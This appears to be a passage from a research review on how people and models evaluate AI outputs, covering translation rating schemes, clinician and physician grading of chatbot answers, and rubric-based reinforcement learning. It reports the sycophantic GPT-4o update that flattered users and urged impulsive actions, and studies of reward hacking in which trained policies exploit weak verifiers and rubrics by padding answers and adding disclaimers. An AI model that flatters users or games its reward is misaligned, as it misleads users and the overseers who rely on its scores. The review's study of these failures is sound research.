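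Kocmi and colleagues tested ESA on English-to-German translations from the 2023 competition, twelve sets by machines and one by people. Eight bilingual raters used ESA, as did ten translators in a second run, and ten professionals with MQM experience used MQM. The typical ESA rater took 34 seconds per segment and the typical MQM rater took 49. Since the MQM raters also earned twice as much per hour, ESA cost about 65% less per segment.

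The cheaper scheme, ESA, ranked the translations as well as MQM did. Of the 78 possible pairs, ESA and the new MQM ratings each put 74 in the same order as the official MQM ratings from 2023. Plain scores without marked errors did worse. So did scores calculated by formula from the ESA marks alone, which suggests that raters' overall judgment adds something to a count of errors. The two groups of ESA raters also agreed with each other more than the new MQM raters did with the official ones (a correlation of 0.48 against 0.28), but the two MQM groups used different software.

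The official MQM raters had marked 3.4 errors per segment, while the new MQM raters marked 0.5 on the same texts with much the same scheme. Kocmi and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to differences between the two groups of raters. Evidently, raters can follow a detailed scheme and still miss errors. The rankings were hardly worse, presumably because raters missed errors in good and bad translations alike.

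### Letting a model mark the errors first

Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024), in *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, had GPT-4 mark likely errors in translations before professional translators saw them. The translators could delete, change or add marks, and then scored the translations themselves. The researchers preferred a model that marked too much, because people can delete a false alarm faster than they can find an unmarked error.

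The assistance saved little time, with raters taking 52 seconds per segment instead of 58. The time per marked error, which Zouhar and colleagues emphasize, fell from 71 seconds to 31. It fell mostly because the finished segments contained over three times as many marks, and the model had supplied most of them. Skipping segments in which the model marks nothing could save more time. It would cut the work by almost a quarter, and would have changed the order of only one pair of systems.

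Agreement between raters' scores rose from 0.38 to 0.53. This is weak evidence of better judgment, because raters who start from the same marks tend to agree even when the marks are wrong. Stronger evidence is that the assisted scores for individual segments matched the official MQM scores somewhat better than the unassisted scores did.

To check whether raters were paying attention, both studies planted errors by replacing a few words with random ones, as in "He postponed the meeting squirrels tense." In the assisted condition, the researchers kept the model's marks off the planted error, so a rater who only checked those marks would miss it.

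| Method | Raters marked the planted error | Raters scored the damaged version lower |
|---|---|---|
| MQM | 76% | 78% |
| ESA | 56% | 86% |
| ESA with AI marks | 71% | 76% |

Assisted raters left 29% of the planted errors unmarked, compared with 44% for unassisted raters, a reduction of about a third. Yet assisted raters failed to give the damaged version a lower score in 24% of cases, compared with 14% for unassisted raters. The two groups were different people, which may account for some of this. Random words are also much easier to notice than a plausible mistranslation.

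Other evidence also suggests that raters didn't accept the model's marks blindly. They edited the marks as often at the end of the job as at the beginning. When the model had marked exactly one error in a segment, they deleted it 28% of the time. They accepted 84% of the model's marks in the document just before one with a planted error, and 73% in the document just after. They seem to have noticed the model's failure and become more careful.

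The final ranking, however, suggests that the marks did influence them. Assisted raters ranked a translation by GPT-4 first, as did the marking model on its own, which was also GPT-4. The official MQM raters had ranked the human translation first. Zouhar and colleagues acknowledge the bias and suggest using two different models to mark the errors. This may be a mild form of over-reliance, in which raters can catch nonsense but still pick up the assistant's bias.

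It is unclear how many of the extra marks pointed to real errors. *In the Blind* (2026) compared another automatic marker, xCOMET, with human marks from the 2025 competition. The marker found 46% of the errors that people had marked, but only 20% of its marks overlapped with a human one. Some of the other marks may be errors that people missed, given how much groups of raters differ. Even so, a rater who accepted most of them would probably accept many false alarms.

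### Whether raters can still tell the best systems apart

WMT adopted ESA in 2024. The next year it used ESA for 14 of the 16 language pairs that people rated and MQM for the other two (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*). In 12 of the 16 pairs, one version scored significantly higher than all the others, so raters could still usually pick a winner. Some of the winning margins were tiny, though, such as 88.4 to 88.2 between the top two English-to-Chinese systems.

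Human translations no longer reliably rank in the top group. In 2025, they did so for 6 of the 15 language pairs that included a human translation, compared with 7 of 11 in Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2024), *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task*. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was in the top group for 14 of the 16 pairs in 2025.

The kind of rater may still matter. In six of the language pairs with a human translation, the raters were mainly professional translators, and the human version reached the top group in five. In the other nine, the raters were a paid crowd of bilingual speakers or a university's mix of linguists, researchers and students, and the human version reached the top group in only one. This fits Freitag's result, but the two sets of raters also worked on different languages. For example, Icelandic and Estonian, where machine translation is weaker,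 both had professional raters.

Raters for English to Ukrainian took only 23 seconds per segment, or about 0.3 seconds per source word, which is roughly how long an ordinary reader needs just to read the source text. Their agreement was still a respectable 0.64. Kocmi and colleagues found that speed did not predict agreement across languages.

A translation researcher who checked the Serbian ratings found obviously wrong words that raters had left unmarked and correct passages that they had marked as errors. Some raters had marked every word of a translation because it used the Latin alphabet instead of Cyrillic, but gave it scores from 10 to 90 points. When the researcher rated 40 documents again, Gemini still did better than the human translation, but two other systems seemed to have been overrated.

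For 2026, WMT switched to a version of ESA in which raters see several translations of a document side by side. *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) tested it with professional translators on English-to-Japanese texts from the 2025 competition. Showing three translations at once, rather than one, cut the time per segment from 78 seconds to 54 and the average difference between two raters' scores for the same translation from 20 points to 17. But raters also marked fewer errors, 1.5 per segment instead of 1.9, and gave higher scores to all ten versions. They may have judged more fairly with the alternatives in view, or checked each translation less thoroughly.

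In a smaller trial that still showed one translation at a time, Zouhar and colleagues added a tutorial and a description of what each range of scores means. Raters then marked more errors (3.5 per segment instead of 2.8) and their scores differed by 13 points instead of 16, but they took 11% longer.

The human translation's rank shows how easily the order at the top now changes. The official 2025 raters put it first for English to Japanese. In the new study, it came fifth when raters saw one translation at a time and third when they saw three at a time, less than two points behind the leader. The study used different raters and only a sample of the official texts, but both groups of raters were professionals.

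The plans for the 2026 round make it harder to compare machine translation systems with human translators. Many language pairs would have no human translation, and WMT (2026) encouraged translators for the other pairs to start from machine output. WMT also decided to have people rate almost every system, whereas earlier rounds had used automatic scores to drop the weaker ones.

### Why other tasks may be harder

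Translation raters have the source text, which contains nearly everything they need to judge a translation. Wen's readers had too little time to read their source text, and GPQA's non-specialists had to search the web. Professional translators could also have translated the text themselves, so they have an independent standard for judging the machine's version. That advantage is shrinking, since raters now often prefer the machine's translation to a professional's.

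Most translation errors are also local, which suits a scheme based on highlighting. A rater can find a wrong word by comparing two sentences. But a faulty program may fail only on an unusual input, with no single line that looks wrong, and a misleading argument may consist of true sentences and leave out the fact that matters. Even in translation, ESA needs a special tag for omissions, because raters cannot highlight missing text.

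The biggest difference from RLHF is that developers mostly did not train these systems against the ratings. Shy-hunyuan-MT was an exception in the 2025 competition. Its developers used two automatic metrics as the training reward, and one of them, xCOMET, is trained to predict human ratings, so it plays the role of a reward model. Shy-hunyuan-MT came first on WMT's automatic scores, which used closely related metrics, in 15 of the 16 language pairs that people rated, but it did not get the highest human score in any of them. Kocmi and colleagues suggest the training as a possible cause. The metrics had exaggerated a real improvement, since human raters still placed the system in their top five for 11 pairs.

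It did fail badly on Egyptian Arabic, where it ranked first on automatic scores but got 3.2 points out of 100 from human raters. Systems often answered in Modern Standard Arabic instead, a mistake that the automatic metrics probably overlook. *In the Blind* describes a similar problem that arose without any training. When its procedure picked the candidate with the best automatic scores, 162 of 3,277 documents came out in the wrong language. In one case, a fluent Russian text beat every Kazakh candidate, although the instructions asked for Kazakh. Anyone who reads Kazakh would reject that text, so human raters are a good safeguard against this kind of reward hacking. The WMT results do not show whether raters would also catch the subtler errors of a system trained on their own ratings.

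## Clinicians and expert testers judging chatbot answers

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, after training it partly on users' ratings. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished the rollout on a Friday and began to withdraw the update completely the following Monday. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

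OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a fuller account. The company trains its models on a mix of reward signals, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. This update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

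Before the release, OpenAI ran automated tests of the model's abilities and behavior. The results generally looked good, but none of these tests tracked sycophancy. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, in which it gave a small number of users the new version and compared their reactions with other users'. Those who tried the new version seemed to like it. In-house experts also talked to the model, and some of them said it felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called this "the wrong call".

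The A/B test was a poor check on this change because it counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, among other things, and OpenAI had just trained the model to do better on those clicks. Approval would probably have risen even if the answers had not improved, as it did in Wen's experiment. The testers' impressions did not depend on the clicks, so their doubts added information that the A/B test could not provide.

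But their warning was vague. Some testers worried about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, although people at OpenAI had been discussing that risk for a while. The account also omits how often testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out fine. If one update in ten is bad, and testers feel uneasy about 70% of the bad ones and 20% of the good ones, their unease raises the probability that an update is bad from 10% to 28%. Most such warnings would then be false alarms, but acting on them would still be worthwhile if releasing a bad update does more than about 2.6 times as much harm as needlessly delaying a good one.

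Such a warning doesn't help a company that releases a model whenever its metrics look good. The programmer Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was letting automated tests and A/B tests overrule the testers. OpenAI has since promised to block a release if qualitative judgments point to problems with the model's behavior, even when A/B tests look good. Until then, the safety tests that could block a release had focused mostly on direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI also began adding tests for sycophancy, which will help with this problem but not with new ones that testers notice before anyone has named them.

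### Agreement that users do not notice

Users may have liked the update partly because this kind of fault is hard to see. Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Cannot See*, had GPT-5.6 reply to about 3,000 Reddit posts from people who were venting or seeking advice. The model answered each post once as a close friend, once as a therapist and once without a role. Both roles gave more comfort than the replies without a role. But the "friend" also endorsed the poster's view of events more often than those replies did, for example by agreeing with the poster's judgment of another person. The "therapist" endorsed it less often and offered other ways of seeing the situation.

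Chi and colleagues then showed 90 of the replies to 94 ordinary adults. On a scale from 0 to 4, the adults rated the friend's replies 2.87 for helpfulness and the therapist's 2.78, a negligible difference. They also filled in a checklist that asked directly about endorsement. About three adults rated each reply, and the majority caught 18 of the 30 instances that two clinically trained raters had both marked, or 60%. With so few instances, the true detection rate could be anywhere from 42% to 75%.

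The trained raters often disagreed about endorsement, with a chance-corrected agreement of 0.40, compared with 0.80 for comfort. Endorsement can also be appropriate, since some people who complain of unfair treatment have been treated unfairly. The study therefore shows that helpfulness ratings barely reflect this behavior, but it doesn't show that the friend's replies did anyone more harm.

### Clinicians' reviews of sensitive conversations

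According to *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI later worked with more than 170 outside psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners over several months on conversations about mental health. Some wrote ideal answers, some rated the safety of models' answers, and others gave general advice. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 answers from a new version of GPT-5 and earlier models, and judged whether each was desirable. OpenAI had chosen conversations likely to produce bad answers. It also scored the new model automatically on larger sets of difficult conversations, using its own written guides to good and bad behavior.

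| Subject | Answers clinicians reviewed | Fall in undesired answers from GPT-4o to new GPT-5, per clinicians | Answers that passed automated tests, previous GPT-5 → new GPT-5 | Share of automated-test failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar symptoms | 677 | 39% | 27% → 92% | 89% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 630 | 52% | 77% → 91% | 61% |
| Emotional reliance on AI | 507 | 42% | 50% → 97% | 94% |

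On all three subjects, the clinicians found a smaller improvement than the automated tests showed. The two results are only roughly comparable, because the clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o, while the automated tests measured it against the previous GPT-5. But OpenAI used the same written guides to teach the model and track its progress, so the model may have learned to satisfy the guides better than it satisfied the clinicians.

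Inconsistent ratings could also explain part of the gap. Two clinicians reached the same verdict on 71 to 77% of answers. If every answer had a right verdict and clinicians made independent, random mistakes, 74% agreement would mean that each misjudged about 15% of the answers. A real fall in undesired answers from 50% to 10% would then look like a fall from 50% to 22%, a reduction of about 55% instead of 80%.

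OpenAI describes this agreement as fair, but how far it exceeds chance depends on how many answers were undesirable. If half were, two clinicians guessing at random in that proportion would agree 50% of the time, and the chance-corrected agreement would be 0.42 to 0.54. If a fifth were, they would agree 68% of the time by guessing, and the corrected agreement would be only 0.09 to 0.28. OpenAI published the relative fall in undesired answers but not the rates themselves.

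In these reports, OpenAI is evaluating its own product. It chose the conversations, wrote the guides and recruited the clinicians. The clinicians who graded the answers came from the same network as those who wrote the ideal answers, and some may have done both. A later change lets ChatGPT keep short notes on warning signs from earlier conversations, and clinicians advised on when to write these notes and how long to use them. The results in OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) come only from internal evaluations.

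### Disagreements about standards

Clinicians' disagreements are often systematic. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 answers from the models behind four chatbots. After training together for 90 minutes, the psychiatrists used eight scales from 1 to 5, with a written description of each score. Their reliability, measured by the intraclass correlation, ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, where 1 would mean identical scores. The intraclass correlation is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the answers rather than between the raters.

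Those numbers overstate the disagreement. If the answers are all of similar quality, even small differences between raters produce a low correlation, and here scores deviated by only about half a point on average. The psychiatrists disagreed more about answers on suicidal thoughts (0.60 points), where a mistake could do more harm, than about answers on ADHD (0.46).

The raters disagreed most about whether the chatbot made its limits clear. One psychiatrist gave 92% of the answers a 2 on this scale, and explained in an interview that a high score required an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional. Another was satisfied if the answer suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy. The first psychiatrist gave a 2 to 96% of the answers that the second gave a 4.

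Part of this conflict of values looks reducible, though Jafari and colleagues call it irreducible. If the criterion had been "the answer states that it comes from an AI", the two psychiatrists would probably have agreed almost every time on whether an answer met it. They would still have disagreed about whether a good answer needs that statement, but whoever wrote the criteria would have decided that for them.

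Other projects show that narrower questions can help. Clinicians who used the safety rubric in *VERA-MH* (2026) reached a chance-corrected agreement of 0.77 on simulated conversations, after its developers had cut the number of questions and arranged them in a set flow. At Google, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) replaced an automated judge's broad principles with yes-or-no clinical items, and the judge's agreement with experts rose from 0.43 to 0.79. Some of that gain may come from asking easier questions, and a rubric's developers can raise agreement by dropping the questions that experts dispute.

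Averaging scores from more experts makes them steadier, but it doesn't resolve a dispute over standards. In *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025), individual counseling experts had a reliability of only 0.20 to 0.26 on four of five scales, while averaging their scores raised the estimates to between 0.79 and 0.84. The two psychiatrists' scores for stating limits would average 3, which neither of them thought was right.

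### Where physicians' verdicts differ

HealthBench, a test that OpenAI published in 2025, makes it possible to study such disagreements on a much larger scale. It contains 5,000 health conversations and grading criteria written by 262 physicians. OpenAI also had physicians, usually two per case, read a conversation, an answer and one criterion, and separately mark the criterion as "met" or "not met". *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyzes 60,896 of these verdicts from 186 physicians, covering 29,511 cases and 34 criteria.

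Physicians disagreed in 22.5% of the cases. Since 77% of all verdicts were "met", two people guessing "met" at that rate would agree about 65% of the time. The physicians' 77.5% agreement was therefore only a little more than a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

Borgohain and Mariathas then worked out where the variation in verdicts came from. With "met" counted as 1 and "not met" as 0, the verdicts have a variance, a measure of their spread, of about 0.18. Physicians' identities accounted for 2.4% of this variance. They would have accounted for much more if some physicians had been strict about everything and others lenient. The criterion accounted for 15.8%, because answers met some criteria much more often than others. The remaining 81.8% depended on the particular case.

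That last figure includes both disagreement between physicians and cases where both physicians agreed that one answer met a criterion and another did not. Borgohain and Mariathas treat it as noise in the physicians' judgment. The disagreement rate allows a rough split between the two. With verdicts of 0 and 1, disagreement within cases adds half the disagreement rate to the variance, or about 0.11 out of 0.18.

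| Source of variation in verdicts | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| How strict the physician is in general | 2.4% |
| How easy the criterion is to meet | 15.8% |
| Differences between answers on which physicians agree | about 23% |
| Disagreement over a particular answer, apart from general strictness | about 59% |

So the physicians differed little in overall strictness but often reacted differently to the same answer. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the verdicts of the seven most unusual physicians, disagreement fell by only 0.06 percentage points. Jafari's psychiatrists, like the professional translators in Freitag's study, did differ in strictness. Yes-or-no criteria may remove much of that difference because they leave raters less room to decide for themselves what deserves a 3 or a 4. This explanation is only plausible, because the raters and tasks also differed between these studies.

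It is hard to predict which cases will divide physicians. The criterion explained only 3.6 to 6.9% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed, so rewriting a few bad criteria would not help much. Criteria that called for more value judgment produced slightly more disagreement. Physicians judging cases in their own specialty did not seem to agree more, but Borgohain and Mariathas had to guess each physician's specialty from the cases that person had graded.

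Missing information had a clearer effect. In a separate process, physicians had labelled some conversations as ambiguous or missing important context, as involving a question that medicine has not settled, or as neither. Physicians grading the answers disagreed in 28.0% of cases with ambiguity or missing context, 13.4% of cases with an unsettled medical question, and 13.2% of cases with neither. Compared with cases that had neither problem, the odds of disagreement were 2.55 times as high when information was missing and about the same when the medical question was unsettled.

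This makes sense if physicians fill in missing facts differently. One might picture a healthy adult with a headache and another an elderly patient on blood thinners, so they would expect different advice. When the evidence is uncertain, both can agree that a good answer should mention the uncertainty. But the criteria may be partly responsible, since physicians also disagreed most (30%) on those about asking the user for more context. These labels explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so most of it would remain even if the conversations were more complete.

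The data also don't show how often physicians would disagree with themselves. No physician graded the same case twice, and 94% of the cases had only two graders. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists examined the same breast biopsies twice and repeated a diagnosis of atypia, a borderline finding, only 53% of the time. If HealthBench's physicians were similarly inconsistent, some of their disagreements would reflect momentary judgments rather than lasting differences of opinion.

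Physicians' inconsistency also affects comparisons with AI graders. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) reports that, on 3,000 HealthBench examples, GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians slightly more than physicians agreed with one another. The scores were 0.707 and 0.681 on macro-F1, which gives equal weight to accuracy on "met" and "not met" verdicts. But a comparison of two physicians includes both people's slips, while GPT-4.1 may be more consistent, so it could match physicians more often without understanding medicine better than they do.

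### Whether implied advice counts

ClinConsensus, a Chinese test built on the same idea (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), shows one way physicians can read the same criterion differently. It has 2,500 medical cases with 30 yes-or-no criteria each. Two groups of physicians judged the same 2,750 answers from 11 language models, and each group gave 82,500 verdicts. The first group had 90 members, 80 of them residents (doctors still in training). The second was more senior, with 45 physicians and no residents.

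The two groups' agreement averaged 0.77 on macro-F1. The residents' group marked 51% of the criteria as met and the senior group 54%, so the groups were about equally strict. Because both figures are close to half, a macro-F1 of 0.77 means the groups agreed on roughly 77% of the verdicts. That is better than the 50% or so that guessing would have produced, and better agreement than HealthBench's physicians achieved. The study cannot show how much of the remaining disagreement came from seniority, because two physicians of the same rank would also disagree on some verdicts.

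Agreement ranged from 0.71 on answers by Kimi K2.5 to 0.84 on answers by DeepSeek V3.2. In one case, a patient with diabetes had high blood pressure, chest tightness and near-fainting. The groups' agreement was 0.92 on an answer by Grok 4.1 Fast but 0.25 on one by Claude Opus 4.6. Since random verdicts would score about 0.5, one group must have accepted much of what the other rejected.

Claude's answer was medically plausible but left several points implicit or general. The disputed criteria required specifics, such as when to seek emergency care, a warning against changing drug doses without advice, and steps to take at home. Some physicians accepted general advice as meeting these criteria, and others didn't. This fits the pattern in HealthBench, where disagreement came mostly from the combination of a particular answer and a particular criterion.

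A grading rule could settle whether implied advice counts, but the right rule may depend on the reader. A patient needs to be told exactly which symptoms call for an ambulance, while a doctor can fill in the details. ClinConsensus contains cases written for both. The rule also has a large effect on scores. GPT-5.1, the main automated grader, marked 37% of the same criteria as met, far fewer than either group of physicians did.

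Written criteria also do not settle how much each item matters. Every ClinConsensus criterion has the same weight, so an answer loses as many points for omitting minor advice as for omitting an emergency warning. Asking experts to write down their priorities may not solve this. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (Lin, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) found that experts' stated criteria did not fully capture how they scored business proposals.

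### Whether physicians can still improve the answers

Language models now do better than physicians on these tests. For ClinConsensus, physicians from top-ranked Chinese hospitals answered 285 of the cases, and other physicians graded their answers, which met an average of 10.2 of the 30 criteria. The models' answers met about 15 criteria according to one group of graders and about 16 according to the other, even though Zheng and colleagues had left out cases that were easy for models.

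The graders and the sets of cases differed, so the size of the gap is uncertain. A score of 10 out of 30 for a practicing physician is also hard to interpret. The physicians may have left out important advice, or the criteria may include many things that a sensible doctor would not bother to write.

OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a more direct comparison. Physicians wrote answers to representative health questions with unlimited time and internet access but no AI. A separate panel of physicians then compared these answers with those of several models, reviewing 3,500 answers in all. The panel rated GPT-5.5 Instant, a model available to free users, above the physicians on accuracy, completeness, communication and other qualities. It also found that the model missed fewer warning signs and more often asked for context when needed.

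Like the A/B test of GPT-4o, this comparison had the product judged by the kind of people whose approval guided it. Physicians have reviewed more than 700,000 example answers for OpenAI, and their feedback shapes how ChatGPT responds to health questions. The panel's verdict deserves more weight than thumbs-up clicks, because experts are harder to mislead than ordinary users and the panel looked for specific failures. But the panel could still have missed errors that physicians tend to overlook, and nobody checked whether patients who followed the advice did better.

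Correcting an answer is also different from writing one, because a physician who would write a less complete answer than the model might still notice that the model had recommended the wrong dose. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that in HealthBench's early tests, physicians could improve answers from September 2024 models by editing them, while physicians working alone scored lowest. By April 2025, newer models were outscoring the physicians. OpenAI's 2026 comparison had no group of physicians who edited the model's answers, so it doesn't show how many of GPT-5.5's remaining mistakes a physician could catch.

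## Training a model against a written rubric

Physicians wrote HealthBench's criteria to test finished models, but developers can also give each training prompt its own rubric and use the score as a reward. A second language model, the verifier, decides whether an answer meets each criterion. Rubrics extend reinforcement learning to open-ended questions without answer keys or unit tests, and people can see which criteria produced a score.

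### From criteria to a reward

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had language models write rubrics for about 40,000 medical and science prompts. One prompt is about how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65 kg man with severe acidosis (too much acid in the blood) in the first four hours. Its rubric gives 5 points each for using the right formula and for recommending about 150 milliequivalents, and 4 for explaining why doctors start with a partial correction. Items worth fewer points cover the steps of the calculation, the patient's data and the meaning of one test result. The last item deducts 1 point if the answer doesn't mention the risk of correcting too fast. Every item, including the penalty, checks whether the answer includes something it should, so an answer that also recommended a harmful second drug would lose no points.

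Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give a general formula for the reward. Each criterion has a weight w, which is positive for something desirable and negative for something undesirable. The verifier's verdict g is 1 if the criterion's description fits the answer and 0 if it does not. The reward is

R = (sum of w·g over positive weights + sum of |w|·(1 − g) over negative weights) / (sum of |w| over all criteria)

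This is the weighted fraction of criteria on which the answer did well, from 0 to 1.

Suppose a rubric lists nine things to include, each with a weight of 1, and one to avoid, with a weight of −1. A short answer that includes three of the nine and leaves out the thing to avoid scores (3 + 1) / 10 = 0.4. A longer answer that includes five of the nine and also the thing to avoid scores 5 / 10 = 0.5. Changing the negative weight to anything below −2 would put the short answer ahead. But no choice of weights penalizes a false claim that no criterion covers.

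Training usually uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that compares several answers to the same prompt. The model might generate 16 answers, and GRPO makes those that score above the group's average more likely in future. If longer answers tend to meet one more criterion than shorter ones, the model will learn to write longer answers.

### When the verifier is wrong

Mahmoud and colleagues wanted to know how much of a rise in rubric score reflects better answers. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 12,500 medical prompts and, in separate runs, on about 19,800 science prompts. The rubrics came from RubricHub, a collection written by language models. In each subject, one run used a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, and another used a strong one, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B.

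A panel of three leading models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) judged the same answers by the same rubrics, but its verdicts were not used in training. Any difference between the verifier's score and the panel's must therefore come from how they applied the rubrics.

Every 25 training steps, the researchers examined the policy's answers to 300 test prompts and identified the criteria that the verifier credited but had not credited at the previous checkpoint. The main measure, the exploitation rate, is the share of these new credits, by weight, that all three panel models rejected. If the verifier newly credits 100 criteria of equal weight and all three models reject 40 of them, the rate is 40%.

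| | Medicine, weak verifier | Medicine, strong verifier | Science, weak verifier | Science, strong verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False credits before training, as a share of all verdicts | 10.3% | 4.8% | 19.8% | 5.5% |
| Exploitation rate during training | 39% → 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend | 63% → 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of training with the weak verifier, the policy's answers did not meet most of the criteria for which they had newly earned credit, according to the panel. The exploitation rate could rise simply because real improvement stopped while the verifier kept making mistakes at a constant rate, but the answers also got slightly worse. In medicine, the panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and then slipped to 0.36, while the verifier's score kept rising. On HealthBench, with GPT-4.1 as the grader, the score similarly rose from 0.21 to 0.29 by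 step 200, then lost about a fifth of that gain. With the strong verifier, the HealthBench score reached 0.32 and stayed there.

Larger policies did not prevent exploitation. When Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical run under the weak verifier with policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the panel gave the policies' answers higher scores, but the exploitation rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

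Before training, the strong verifier gave 53% fewer false credits than the weak one in medicine and 72% fewer in science. Over the whole of training, it gave about 86% fewer. The two counts are not quite comparable, because the first used a majority of the panel to define a false credit and the second used a unanimous panel. Still, the advantage of a better grader evidently does not have to shrink when a policy trains against it, although it did in Wang's experiment with school maths.

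Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 false credits into three kinds. One of their example criteria requires an answer to state that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass during pregnancy, which dilutes the blood. A verifier could go wrong on it in each of these ways:

- **Partial credit for a compound criterion (36% of cases).** The answer gives the change in plasma volume but leaves out the dilution, and the verifier accepts half of the requirement as the whole.
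- **Treating implied content as stated (35%).** The answer says only that mild anemia is normal in pregnancy, and the verifier fills in the explanation itself.
- **Imprecise matching (29%).** The answer discusses blood volume in pregnancy in general terms, and the verifier accepts the right topic in place of the specific claim.

The verifiers had instructions to credit a criterion only if the answer met every part of it. Both made the three kinds of error in nearly the same proportions, which barely changed during training. The policy seems to have found more ways to exploit the same kinds of error rather than new kinds. However, a language model also sorted the errors into these kinds.

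Some of these apparent errors may be differences in standards. ClinConsensus showed that physicians disagree about whether implied advice meets a criterion, and the panel may be stricter than many of them. Mahmoud and colleagues compared all the models with medical and science experts on about 3,200 verdicts per subject. The strong verifier and the unanimous panel both scored 80 on macro-F1, while the weak verifier scored 76 in medicine and 75 in science.

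The panel therefore agrees with the experts no more than the strong verifier does. Its rejection of 15 to 28% of the strong verifier's new credits may partly reflect disagreement between equally good graders. The weak verifier's results are more convincing, because it agreed less with the experts and its exploitation rate climbed steadily. However, the comparison with the experts used answers from older GPT-4 models, so it does not show how well the panel judges answers from a policy that has adapted to a verifier.

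*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) avoids this uncertainty by planting known biases in a verifier, so the researchers know which weakness the policy can exploit. However, planted biases may differ from those that verifiers have naturally.

### When the rubric leaves something out

A policy can also exploit a rubric that the verifier applies correctly. Mahmoud and colleagues tested for this by comparing the untrained model's answers to 500 prompts with those of the medical policy trained with the strong verifier. The three panel models judged each pair twice, once with the rubric and once without it. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they didn't.

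The judges without the rubric also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities:

| Quality | Untrained model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Approval under the rubric rose while correctness fell, even though the verifier was good, probably because the rubrics gave little weight to avoiding errors. Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model classify 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight went to the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of formatting, while 8.6% went to avoiding errors or unwanted content. Rubric writers can easily list facts that an answer should contain, but they can't foresee every false or irrelevant thing a model might add.

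During training, the share of presence criteria that the policy met rose from 28% to 43%, while the share of avoidance criteria it met fell from 52% to 50%. The policy improved most on the easiest criteria. For safety disclaimers, which a model can add to almost any medical answer, the share met rose from 26% to 60%. Criteria for specific factual statements carried about half of the total weight, but the share met rose only from 21% to 34%.

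The average answer grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. On a given prompt, checkpoints that met more presence criteria also tended to make more factual claims (correlation of 0.44) and more false ones (0.20), but the proportion of false claims was no higher. The policy may therefore make more errors mainly because it makes more claims.

Some rubrics did include a general criterion such as "no medically incorrect statements", but these criteria made up only 3.6% of the weight. They also penalized only the first error in an answer, because each was graded yes or no. The untrained model already failed them about two-thirds of the time.

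A stronger verifier reduced the fall in overall quality, as judged without the rubric, from 2.26 points to 0.95 in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. Even in science, the policy trained with the stronger verifier won only 37.6% of comparisons with the untrained model.

The instructions given to the judges without a rubric probably exaggerated the contrast. These judges were told to pay special attention to factual correctness, and to score an answer that listed many items, several of them wrong, below a shorter, accurate one. They also rated conciseness, and that rating fell by far the most. They were therefore looking for the faults that the rubrics ignored. This is a reasonable way to find those faults, but it doesn't show which answers patients or doctors would prefer, since neither group was asked.

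The effect was weaker when Mahmoud and colleagues compared the same two models on HealthBench, whose physician-written criteria give 22.5% of their weight to avoidance. On prompts where both methods of judging produced a winner, judges with the rubric chose the trained model 68% of the time, while judges without it chose the untrained model 57% of the time. But the training had still used RubricHub, so the weaker effect does not show that training on physicians' criteria would have done less harm.

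The study also used only policies that were small by current standards, and stronger models might add facts without adding so many errors. Each setting had only one training run, so nobody knows how much the figures would vary between runs. The authors work at Scale AI, a company that sells training data and could benefit if cheap, machine-written rubrics look unreliable. However, researchers there also wrote *Rubrics as Rewards*, which is much more favorable to such rubrics.

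### What rubric rewards have improved

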